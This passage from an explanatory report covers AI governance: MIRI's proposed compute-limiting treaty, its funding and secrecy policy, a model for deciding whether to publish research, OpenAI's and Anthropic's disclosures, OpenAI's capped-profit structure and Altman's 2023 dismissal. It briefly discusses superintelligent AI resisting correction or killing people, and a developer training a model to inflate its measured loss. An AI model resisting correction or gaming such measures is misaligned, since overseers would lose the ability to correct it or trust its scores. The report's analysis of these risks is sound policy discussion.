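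The agreement limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and monitors can pause the run |
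| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are well below the amount of computation developers were already using. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low cost, had used about four times the prohibited amount. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low.

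Inspectors cannot see a computation from outside, so the agreement controls the chips. Frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Member states would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through evidence such as sales records, electricity consumption and intelligence work. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

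The chip limit is low so that someone who hid a cluster of the largest permitted size would need years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP, although they could still train a small model. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since suggested that the factor might be 60 a year, in which case the same reduction would take about seven months.

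The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and more capable general-purpose AI, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could check on them through interviews and protected whistleblowers. Even so, the research restrictions are the hardest part to verify, because inspectors can't detect an idea by the space or electricity it uses.

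A council, at first made up of the US and China, would govern by unanimous consent, which addresses the unilateralist's curse. If two actors like those in the first section's example had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of wrongly approving a harmful step would fall from about 16% to about 2.5%.

But unanimity makes it harder to enforce the rules against the two members that matter most. The council confirms violations and decides on the response, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Members could still act on intelligence they gather themselves. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The council would review these actions. The threat of attack might be credible against a small state, but an attack between two nuclear powers could start the kind of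 war the agreement is meant to prevent. Either country could also leave with twelve months' notice.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of AI, the US would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

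Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as alignment takes, potentially decades, and would want the field to have years of success in solving alignment problems before anyone lifted it. Many AI developers hope to solve alignment faster by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be dangerous to rely on before it was solved.

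The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a middle position. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would be far easier to negotiate than an open-ended ban, and it would be enough if researchers can solve alignment in ten years of careful work. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that anyone can know in advance how long a pause needs to be.

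The largest obstacle is political. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still acknowledged that the will to adopt such an agreement did not exist. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and giving notice of large training runs. Anthropic has moved slightly in their direction. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. An option to pause is close to the off-switch MIRI requested in 2024, but much less than a halt.

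### The book and AI StopWatch

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so cannot choose what goals a system will have. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yudkowsky and Soares say the title is not hyperbole and applies to any superintelligence built with methods remotely like today's.

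The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers ranged from the economist Ben Bernanke to the political strategist Steve Bannon, but reviewers were divided, according to MIRI (2025). In January 2026 Congressman Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing, and in February he cited it when he announced plans for legislation on controlling AI. MIRI (2026) welcomed this but said a national law would not replace international coordination.

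Few experts are as pessimistic as the book. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10% chance of extinction is already unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This makes a strong case for drastic precautions, but it does not show that a halt is the best one. At a 10% risk, the choice depends much more than it would at 95% on whether measures short of a halt would remove most of the risk, and on how much a long delay would harm people who might have benefited from AI.

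Some critics complain that MIRI presents almost no experiments. Defenders reply that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, and that a sound argument from how training works is still evidence. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models understand ordinary human values well, and that this should count against MIRI's older warnings about machines that follow instructions in disastrously literal ways. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty is making it care.

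The disagreement is partly about what would count as evidence. Optimists expect the good behaviour of today's models to carry over, at least in part, to more capable ones. MIRI expects the serious failures to appear only in systems powerful enough to resist correction, so good behaviour in weaker systems does little to change its view. MIRI may be right, but this makes its position very hard to disprove before it would be too late.

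MIRI is trying to reach a wider audience, but research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI says it hopes that readers who come for these subjects will be more willing to consider its views on extinction. It used to write mainly for technical readers, and now competes for attention with other outlets that cover AI.

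### Donors and directors

MIRI sells almost nothing, and the bestselling book cost more to produce and promote than it earned. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, and for several years MIRI relied on money from earlier gifts. Between 2022 and 2024 it took in less than $2 million a year and spent several times as much. It had 32 employees in 2022, according to Intellispect. In its tax return for 2024, MIRI (2025) reported income of $1.53 million, including $596,000 from donations and $894,000 from investments. It spent $6.51 million that year, as ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows, and ended the year with net assets of $15.2 million.

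In 2025 MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million and end the year with $10 million. It aims to hold two years' spending in reserve, so in December it ran its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, added $1.6 million in matching money. MIRI had wondered whether people who once funded mathematics would fund a campaign. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) partly answers this question by reporting that 155 of the donors had given before and that they provided 62% of the $1.8 million.

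Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave it $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, and by March its communications team had grown from five people to 13. Its middle projection for spending in 2026 was $8 million, a little more than Anthropic's average hourly revenue in the third quarter of that year.

Moskovitz's gift made up about 60% of what MIRI raised in those few months. A donor of that size has no vote and cannot remove a director, but MIRI would have to shrink if such gifts stopped. Some of its backers also have money in the industry it wants to halt. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. A halt would probably reduce the value of those investments, so the donations are hardly an attempt to profit from MIRI's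 campaign. Donors who give because they are alarmed create a less obvious pressure, since MIRI's leaders could lose their funding if they came to think the danger was smaller and said so. Soares at least seems to believe what he says. He told Tech Times UK (*AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out*, 2026) that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade.

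MIRI's board of directors has the final say over its money and strategy. When Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, he did not join the board, while Soares, who became president, kept his seat, according to *Announcing MIRI’s new CEO and leadership team*. The chief executive therefore answers to a board that includes his predecessor. Outside auditors approved the 2025 accounts in MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report*, but auditors don't assess whether the strategy is sensible. MIRI is also registered with California's attorney general, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, but the attorney general would also have little basis for objecting to a poor strategy.

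MIRI's legal purpose, to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, leaves its directors a great deal of freedom. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* lists four ways of pursuing it: to do research, to raise awareness, to give advice and, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". MIRI's refusal to build AGI is thus a decision of its present leaders. A later board could reverse it without changing the charity's stated purpose, though building AGI would take far more money than MIRI has ever had.

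The structure does remove the commercial pressures described in the first section. When MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their main research programme in 2020, they could say so publicly without lowering a share price. OpenAI or Anthropic would find it much harder to announce that their central plan had failed, because their investors and staff could lose so much money.

MIRI has that freedom but very little power over anyone else. It has no frontier model of its own and no seat on the board of a company that has one, so it depends on developers for much of what it knows about the most capable systems. US tax law limits how much it can lobby, so it leaves part of that work to allied organisations. It cannot delay a release at OpenAI or Anthropic unless a government or the company itself agrees. In March 2026 Soares planned to speak at a march in San Francisco that called on the heads of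 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause if every other major developer did the same.

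## Deciding what research to publish

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its research private, partly because it feared helping AI developers build AGI sooner. OpenAI initially promised openness, but it now also publishes far less about how it builds its models than it used to.

Scientists normally publish so that others can find their mistakes and build on their results. This is very important in safety research, because a developer that relies on a flawed method may discover the flaw only when a powerful system fails. But some safety findings can also be used to advance AI capabilities. For example, a method for working out what a neural network has learned could help engineers make the network more capable as well as detect a dangerous goal.

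### Weighing a publication

Let b be the reduction in catastrophic risk if others can use and check a finding. Let p be the chance that the finding also helps developers build more capable systems, h the risk this would add, and d the chance that those developers would soon have found it anyway. Publishing lowers the total risk if

b > p(1 − d)h.

Suppose a research group has invented a way to inspect neural networks, and that publishing it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Publishing would also have a 20% chance of speeding up AI development, which would add one percentage point to the risk. If nobody else would find the method, the expected harm is 0.2 points, twice the benefit, so the group should keep the method private. If there is a 60% chance that developers would soon find it themselves, the expected harm falls to 0.08 points and publishing is slightly better.

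The group could also wait and publish later, since it cannot take back a published result. Suppose a year's study would show whether the method is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a quarter. The group would then have an 80% chance of publishing safely and gaining 0.075 points, for an average gain of 0.06 points, compared with 0.02 from publishing at once. If the group would learn nothing during the year, however, waiting would only reduce the benefit.

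In practice all these numbers are guesses, and the people making them have a stake in the answer. Academics build careers on publications, while companies may lose an advantage by publishing. The unilateralist's curse also applies. If several groups have the same finding, the one least worried about the risk will publish it, even if the others would not.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. It could also share a result with selected outsiders, such as another closed research group.

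Soares explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's theory of alignment turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. But probability theory, which mathematicians had developed long before for other reasons, was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which example its ideas would resemble, so it preferred to delay publishing, perhaps for a very long time.

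MIRI also meant its secrecy to help researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where it was understood that discussions would stay private. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before making it public. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impression. Soares added that writing for outsiders took time and that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to them.

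These reasons are in some tension, because ideas too obscure to help anyone are unlikely to speed up AI. Soares answered that the danger lay years ahead, when others might have developed the ideas further. He accepted that this danger mattered less if AGI was close, since AGI would then come from deep learning, which MIRI's work had little to do with. AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, so the policy probably prevented little harm.

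Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, scientists elsewhere would give it less feedback, and donors would have less to judge it by. Recruitment did fall behind MIRI's goal of adding ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three additions so far and gave six to eight as the most likely total. MIRI was looking for unusual people, so the policy may not have been the cause. MIRI also made exceptions, such as letting Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, keep his research public by default.

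The loss of outside criticism was probably more serious. In 2018 Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but two years later he reported that it had largely failed. Outsiders had seen almost none of the technical details, so they could not have caught a problem earlier, and other researchers could learn little from the failure. Criticism might not have helped, since Soares said many readers had misunderstood even the papers MIRI did publish. Donors were more forgiving than he had feared. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, while the policy was in force.

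### OpenAI from 2015 to GPT-4

When OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. In private they already saw openness as temporary. Sutskever wrote to Musk and other colleagues in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was right for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits. OpenAI released this email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

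OpenAI told the public something similar in its 2018 Charter. It published most of its research at the time, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

The first big test was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on about eight million web pages. It could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about the model but held back the training data, the training code and all but the smallest version. It released the larger versions over the next nine months.

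| Date of release | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave the larger models to outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The largest model scored 6.91, only slightly more than the 6.72 of the next largest, which suggested that the final release would add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for particular ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI considered this too low to rely on the detector alone. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

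By then, withholding the full model was largely ineffective. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in August two master's students at Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The lack of misuse does not show whether the caution was justified, because OpenAI would have seen the same result whether the delay prevented harm or GPT-2 was never dangerous. But releasing the model in stages let OpenAI gather evidence before deciding whether to release the full version.

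OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training data in a 2020 paper, but sold access to the model instead of releasing it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped describing how it built its main models. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method. Since August 2025, OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models, but it has not described its best models in as much detail as GPT-3.

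### Telling safety from commerce

OpenAI said it left these details out of the GPT-4 report because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In an interview with *The Verge* that week, Sutskever said that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

A company that withholds a method usually protects both the public and its own lead, so an outsider cannot infer its motive from the decision alone. The terms of the secrecy are better evidence. With GPT-2, OpenAI named the misuse it feared, let outside researchers study the larger models, and released the largest one after looking for signs of harm. With GPT-4, it said it would share further details with some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific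 openness, but it set no condition for publishing those details. Motives are easier still to infer when safety and competition favour different decisions, for instance when a company publishes something that helps its rivals. Even an organisation with nothing to sell can benefit from secrecy, as MIRI did when it avoided the work of defending its ideas.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

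Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). This described two new attacks that researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK was still a candidate in a US standards process, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, so publishing the attack could help stop a weak design from becoming a standard. In the formula above, h was close to zero in July, whereas in December an attacker might have used a published method against live systems.

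Outsiders could also test the July results. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that anyone could run the HAWK attack code, at least on a weakened version of the scheme, and see whether it recovered secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but human experts may still have to judge whether the theorem states the right thing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green welcomed such public attacks because the internet is now changing its cryptography, and designs that survive them will deserve more confidence.

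In December most outsiders had to trust what the companies or a government told them. Bitcoin's owners, for example, could not tell from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind its signatures was affected. Official warnings were confusing. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries on 2 December as a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

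The case for withholding the methods is nevertheless strong. System owners can protect themselves without knowing the attack by switching to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. However, two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may soon do the same, and secrecy may protect organisations that are slower to switch for only a short time.

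The reason for keeping the dates of discovery secret is less clear. They might help rivals or attackers estimate how difficult the work was, but without them outsiders cannot judge how promptly the companies reported their discoveries. Telling the US government first also gave it an advantage over other countries that rely on the same cryptography. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it can use weaknesses that others have not yet fixed. The Rupture Brief objects that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult.

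### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Two weeks earlier OpenAI had published something that most developers keep secret. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading those before it, the loss is

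L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the related measure after which OpenAI named its post, is e^L.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a sample of its own code. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI calculated the loss in the usual way, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

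OpenAI published its scores but kept the methods behind them private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He thought it more urgent that developers agree on shared safety measures, and proposed loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, as one basis for common limits. This is some evidence of a safety motive for publishing, though a steep improvement is also good publicity with investors and recruits.

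Because OpenAI had published the record, outsiders could analyse and debate it within days. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replied that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the recent rate may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured the loss had produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted that OpenAI admitted having little test data.

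Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, which it did on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and presented Anthropic's loss curve as a response in kind. One company's disclosure had thus made it easier for a rival to follow.

The two curves are not directly comparable, because the companies use different test data and may divide text into tokens differently. Outsiders also cannot rerun OpenAI's test, because it uses private code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all developers. It adds that a developer could manipulate its score, for instance by training a capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its measured loss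 infinite on ordinary text. Technical auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, which the companies do not publish.

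## OpenAI from 2015 to 2023: nonprofit control, capped profit and the dismissal of Sam Altman

A charity's board had the final say over all of OpenAI while the organisation moved from publishing its research to selling access to it. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

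### Why OpenAI added a for-profit arm

As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations, according to the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). Musk, who had provided much of its early money, suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. Altman later testified, in a lawsuit Musk brought against the company, that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got slightly less than half of that (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

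Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers had found that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. OpenAI (2019) expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, the judge asked Sutskever whether anyone could have made the technology powerful without large amounts of capital. He answered that it was "the difference between an ant and a cat", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. OpenAI also wanted to offer researchers something like the shares that start-ups give their staff, but it had no shares to give because it was a charity.

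An ordinary company could have raised the money, but its owners would have controlled it. In 2017 Musk sought control of a for-profit OpenAI. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, refused to give him or anyone else that control, according to emails from the trial that Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) described. Altman later recalled someone saying that as a nonprofit "not enough will happen" and as a for-profit "too much will happen". The founders settled on a company that could take investors' money but that the nonprofit would control.

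*Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman as saying in 2023 that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit". The failed fundraising of 2018 supports him, but only on donations. Whether another source of money existed matters less than what investors and staff could do once they had a stake, because the founders designed the new structure to limit their power.

### The chain of control

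By 2023 the structure had four levels. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes them from the top down:

| Entity | Role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity, whose board governed everything below it |
| OpenAI GP LLC | A managing company that the charity wholly owned, and through which it ran the for-profit companies |
| A holding company | Held the stakes of the charity, the staff and most investors, and owned most of the operating company |
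| OpenAI Global, LLC | The capped-profit operating company, in which Microsoft had a minority interest |

The charity controlled the for-profit through the managing company. In the original 2019 design, the for-profit was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money and have no part in running it. The managing company was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, so the charity could keep control however much money others put in. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, infer from a tax return that the charity's own financial interest in the operating company was 50% or less.

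Keeping control also helped protect the charity's tax exemption. Aprill and colleagues cite a 2003 decision in which a federal appeals court presumed that a nonprofit's work through a partnership serves its exempt purpose if the nonprofit retains control.

The operating company warned investors in its agreement that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so, and that they would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board could put all the company's cash back into research without owing investors anything. Microsoft invested about $13 billion, partly as cloud computing, but had no board seat and no vote (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

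OpenAI also had rules against conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. On decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts, only directors without a stake could vote. The rules did not cover the staff, to whom OpenAI had deliberately given a stake.

The board also decided when OpenAI had "attained AGI", using roughly the definition in the Charter. Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point, so a finding that OpenAI had attained AGI would have denied Microsoft what might have been OpenAI's most valuable technology, as VentureBeat reported. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the governance of AGI was reserved for the nonprofit.

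There was no agreed test for AGI, however, and declaring it would have brought the board into conflict with the company that supplied OpenAI's computers. The board never declared AGI, and Willison concluded from a new contract in April 2026 that the clause no longer applied.

### How the profit cap worked

The cap limited what each investor could receive. If someone invests an amount I, the cap is m times the investment, and the stake eventually returns R, then

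investor's share = the smaller of R and mI,

nonprofit's share = whatever is left.

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. If one of them put in $10 million and the stake returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion (100 × $10 million) and the nonprofit would get the remaining $4 billion.

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later investors to accept lower multiples because they were taking less risk. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was already a single-digit multiple. The table compares a 100-fold cap with an illustrative fivefold cap on a $10 million investment.

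| Total return on the stake | 100-fold cap: investor / nonprofit | Fivefold cap: investor / nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million / $0 | $50 million / $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million / $0 | $50 million / $450 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion / $4 billion | $50 million / $4.95 billion |

A 100-fold cap would therefore limit returns only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. TechCrunch reported at the time that some people doubted whether the cap would make OpenAI any different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI in effect replied that it expected such success. It predicted that AGI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe to investors and staff, in which case nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit.

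The cap did less to change how investors behaved before their returns reached it. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold under a 100-fold cap wants further growth as much as any shareholder does. A later rule change also allowed the first-round cap to rise, and if it rose fast enough, it would never take effect. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

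### The board before November 2023

In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The five who did not included Karnofsky, whose grant-making organisation was also MIRI's largest funder, and Shivon Zilis, an investor close to Musk.

By November 2023 several outside directors had left, leaving the three employees and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Altman had told the Senate in May that most directors were independent, but employees now held three of the six seats.

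The departures also made it possible to remove Altman. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing him for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He and the three outside directors held four of the six votes, the smallest possible majority.

Relations had been poor for some time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Robertson and colleagues report that Zilis, then still a director, said the whole board had expressed extreme concern.

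The directors also learned that Altman controlled OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and they thought he had not been candid with them about his interest in it. Altman testified that he controlled the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it.

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In a 2024 podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of then lying to other directors to push her off the board. According to trial testimony, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but the director denied saying this. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a board member and had at one point supported removing her.

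Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three outside directors and sent it only to them. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever testified that if Altman had heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board told Altman he was dismissed. By his account, the directors said only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop. In the post, OpenAI (2023) said his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman,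 though he was to keep his job. Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including Pachocki, then the director of research.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning. He testified that he asked directors for their reasons but got no clear answer, and that the affair was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". Within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

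Over the weekend the company told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with its financial, business, safety or security practices. Fortune (2023) reported that the company blamed a "breakdown in communications". By Saturday there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted Altman to return.

The directors were also talking to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Toner testified that a merger was "worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were much keener than he was, but Toner has publicly disputed this. The talks were very short, and Sutskever said they ended because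 Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

On Sunday 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Murati went back to her old job.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who came. Murati's name headed the list of signatures, and Sutskever also signed, three days after voting for the dismissal.

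Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and by Wednesday he and Brockman had their jobs back. The new board was Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. The old board prevailed on some points, since neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat and the new directors later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

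### The directors' reasons

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. After reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, the firm's lawyers concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman. They found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances, though many people had guessed at the time that the board thought Altman was developing AI too fast.

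According to the summary, the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, and the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But they had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they had not expected the company to fall into turmoil. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it justified removal, the question the board had to answer.

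OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check how the law firm weighed the evidence. The new directors who commissioned the review also had an interest in a finding that would end the dispute. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that WilmerHale, in her view, had not told the public what really happened.

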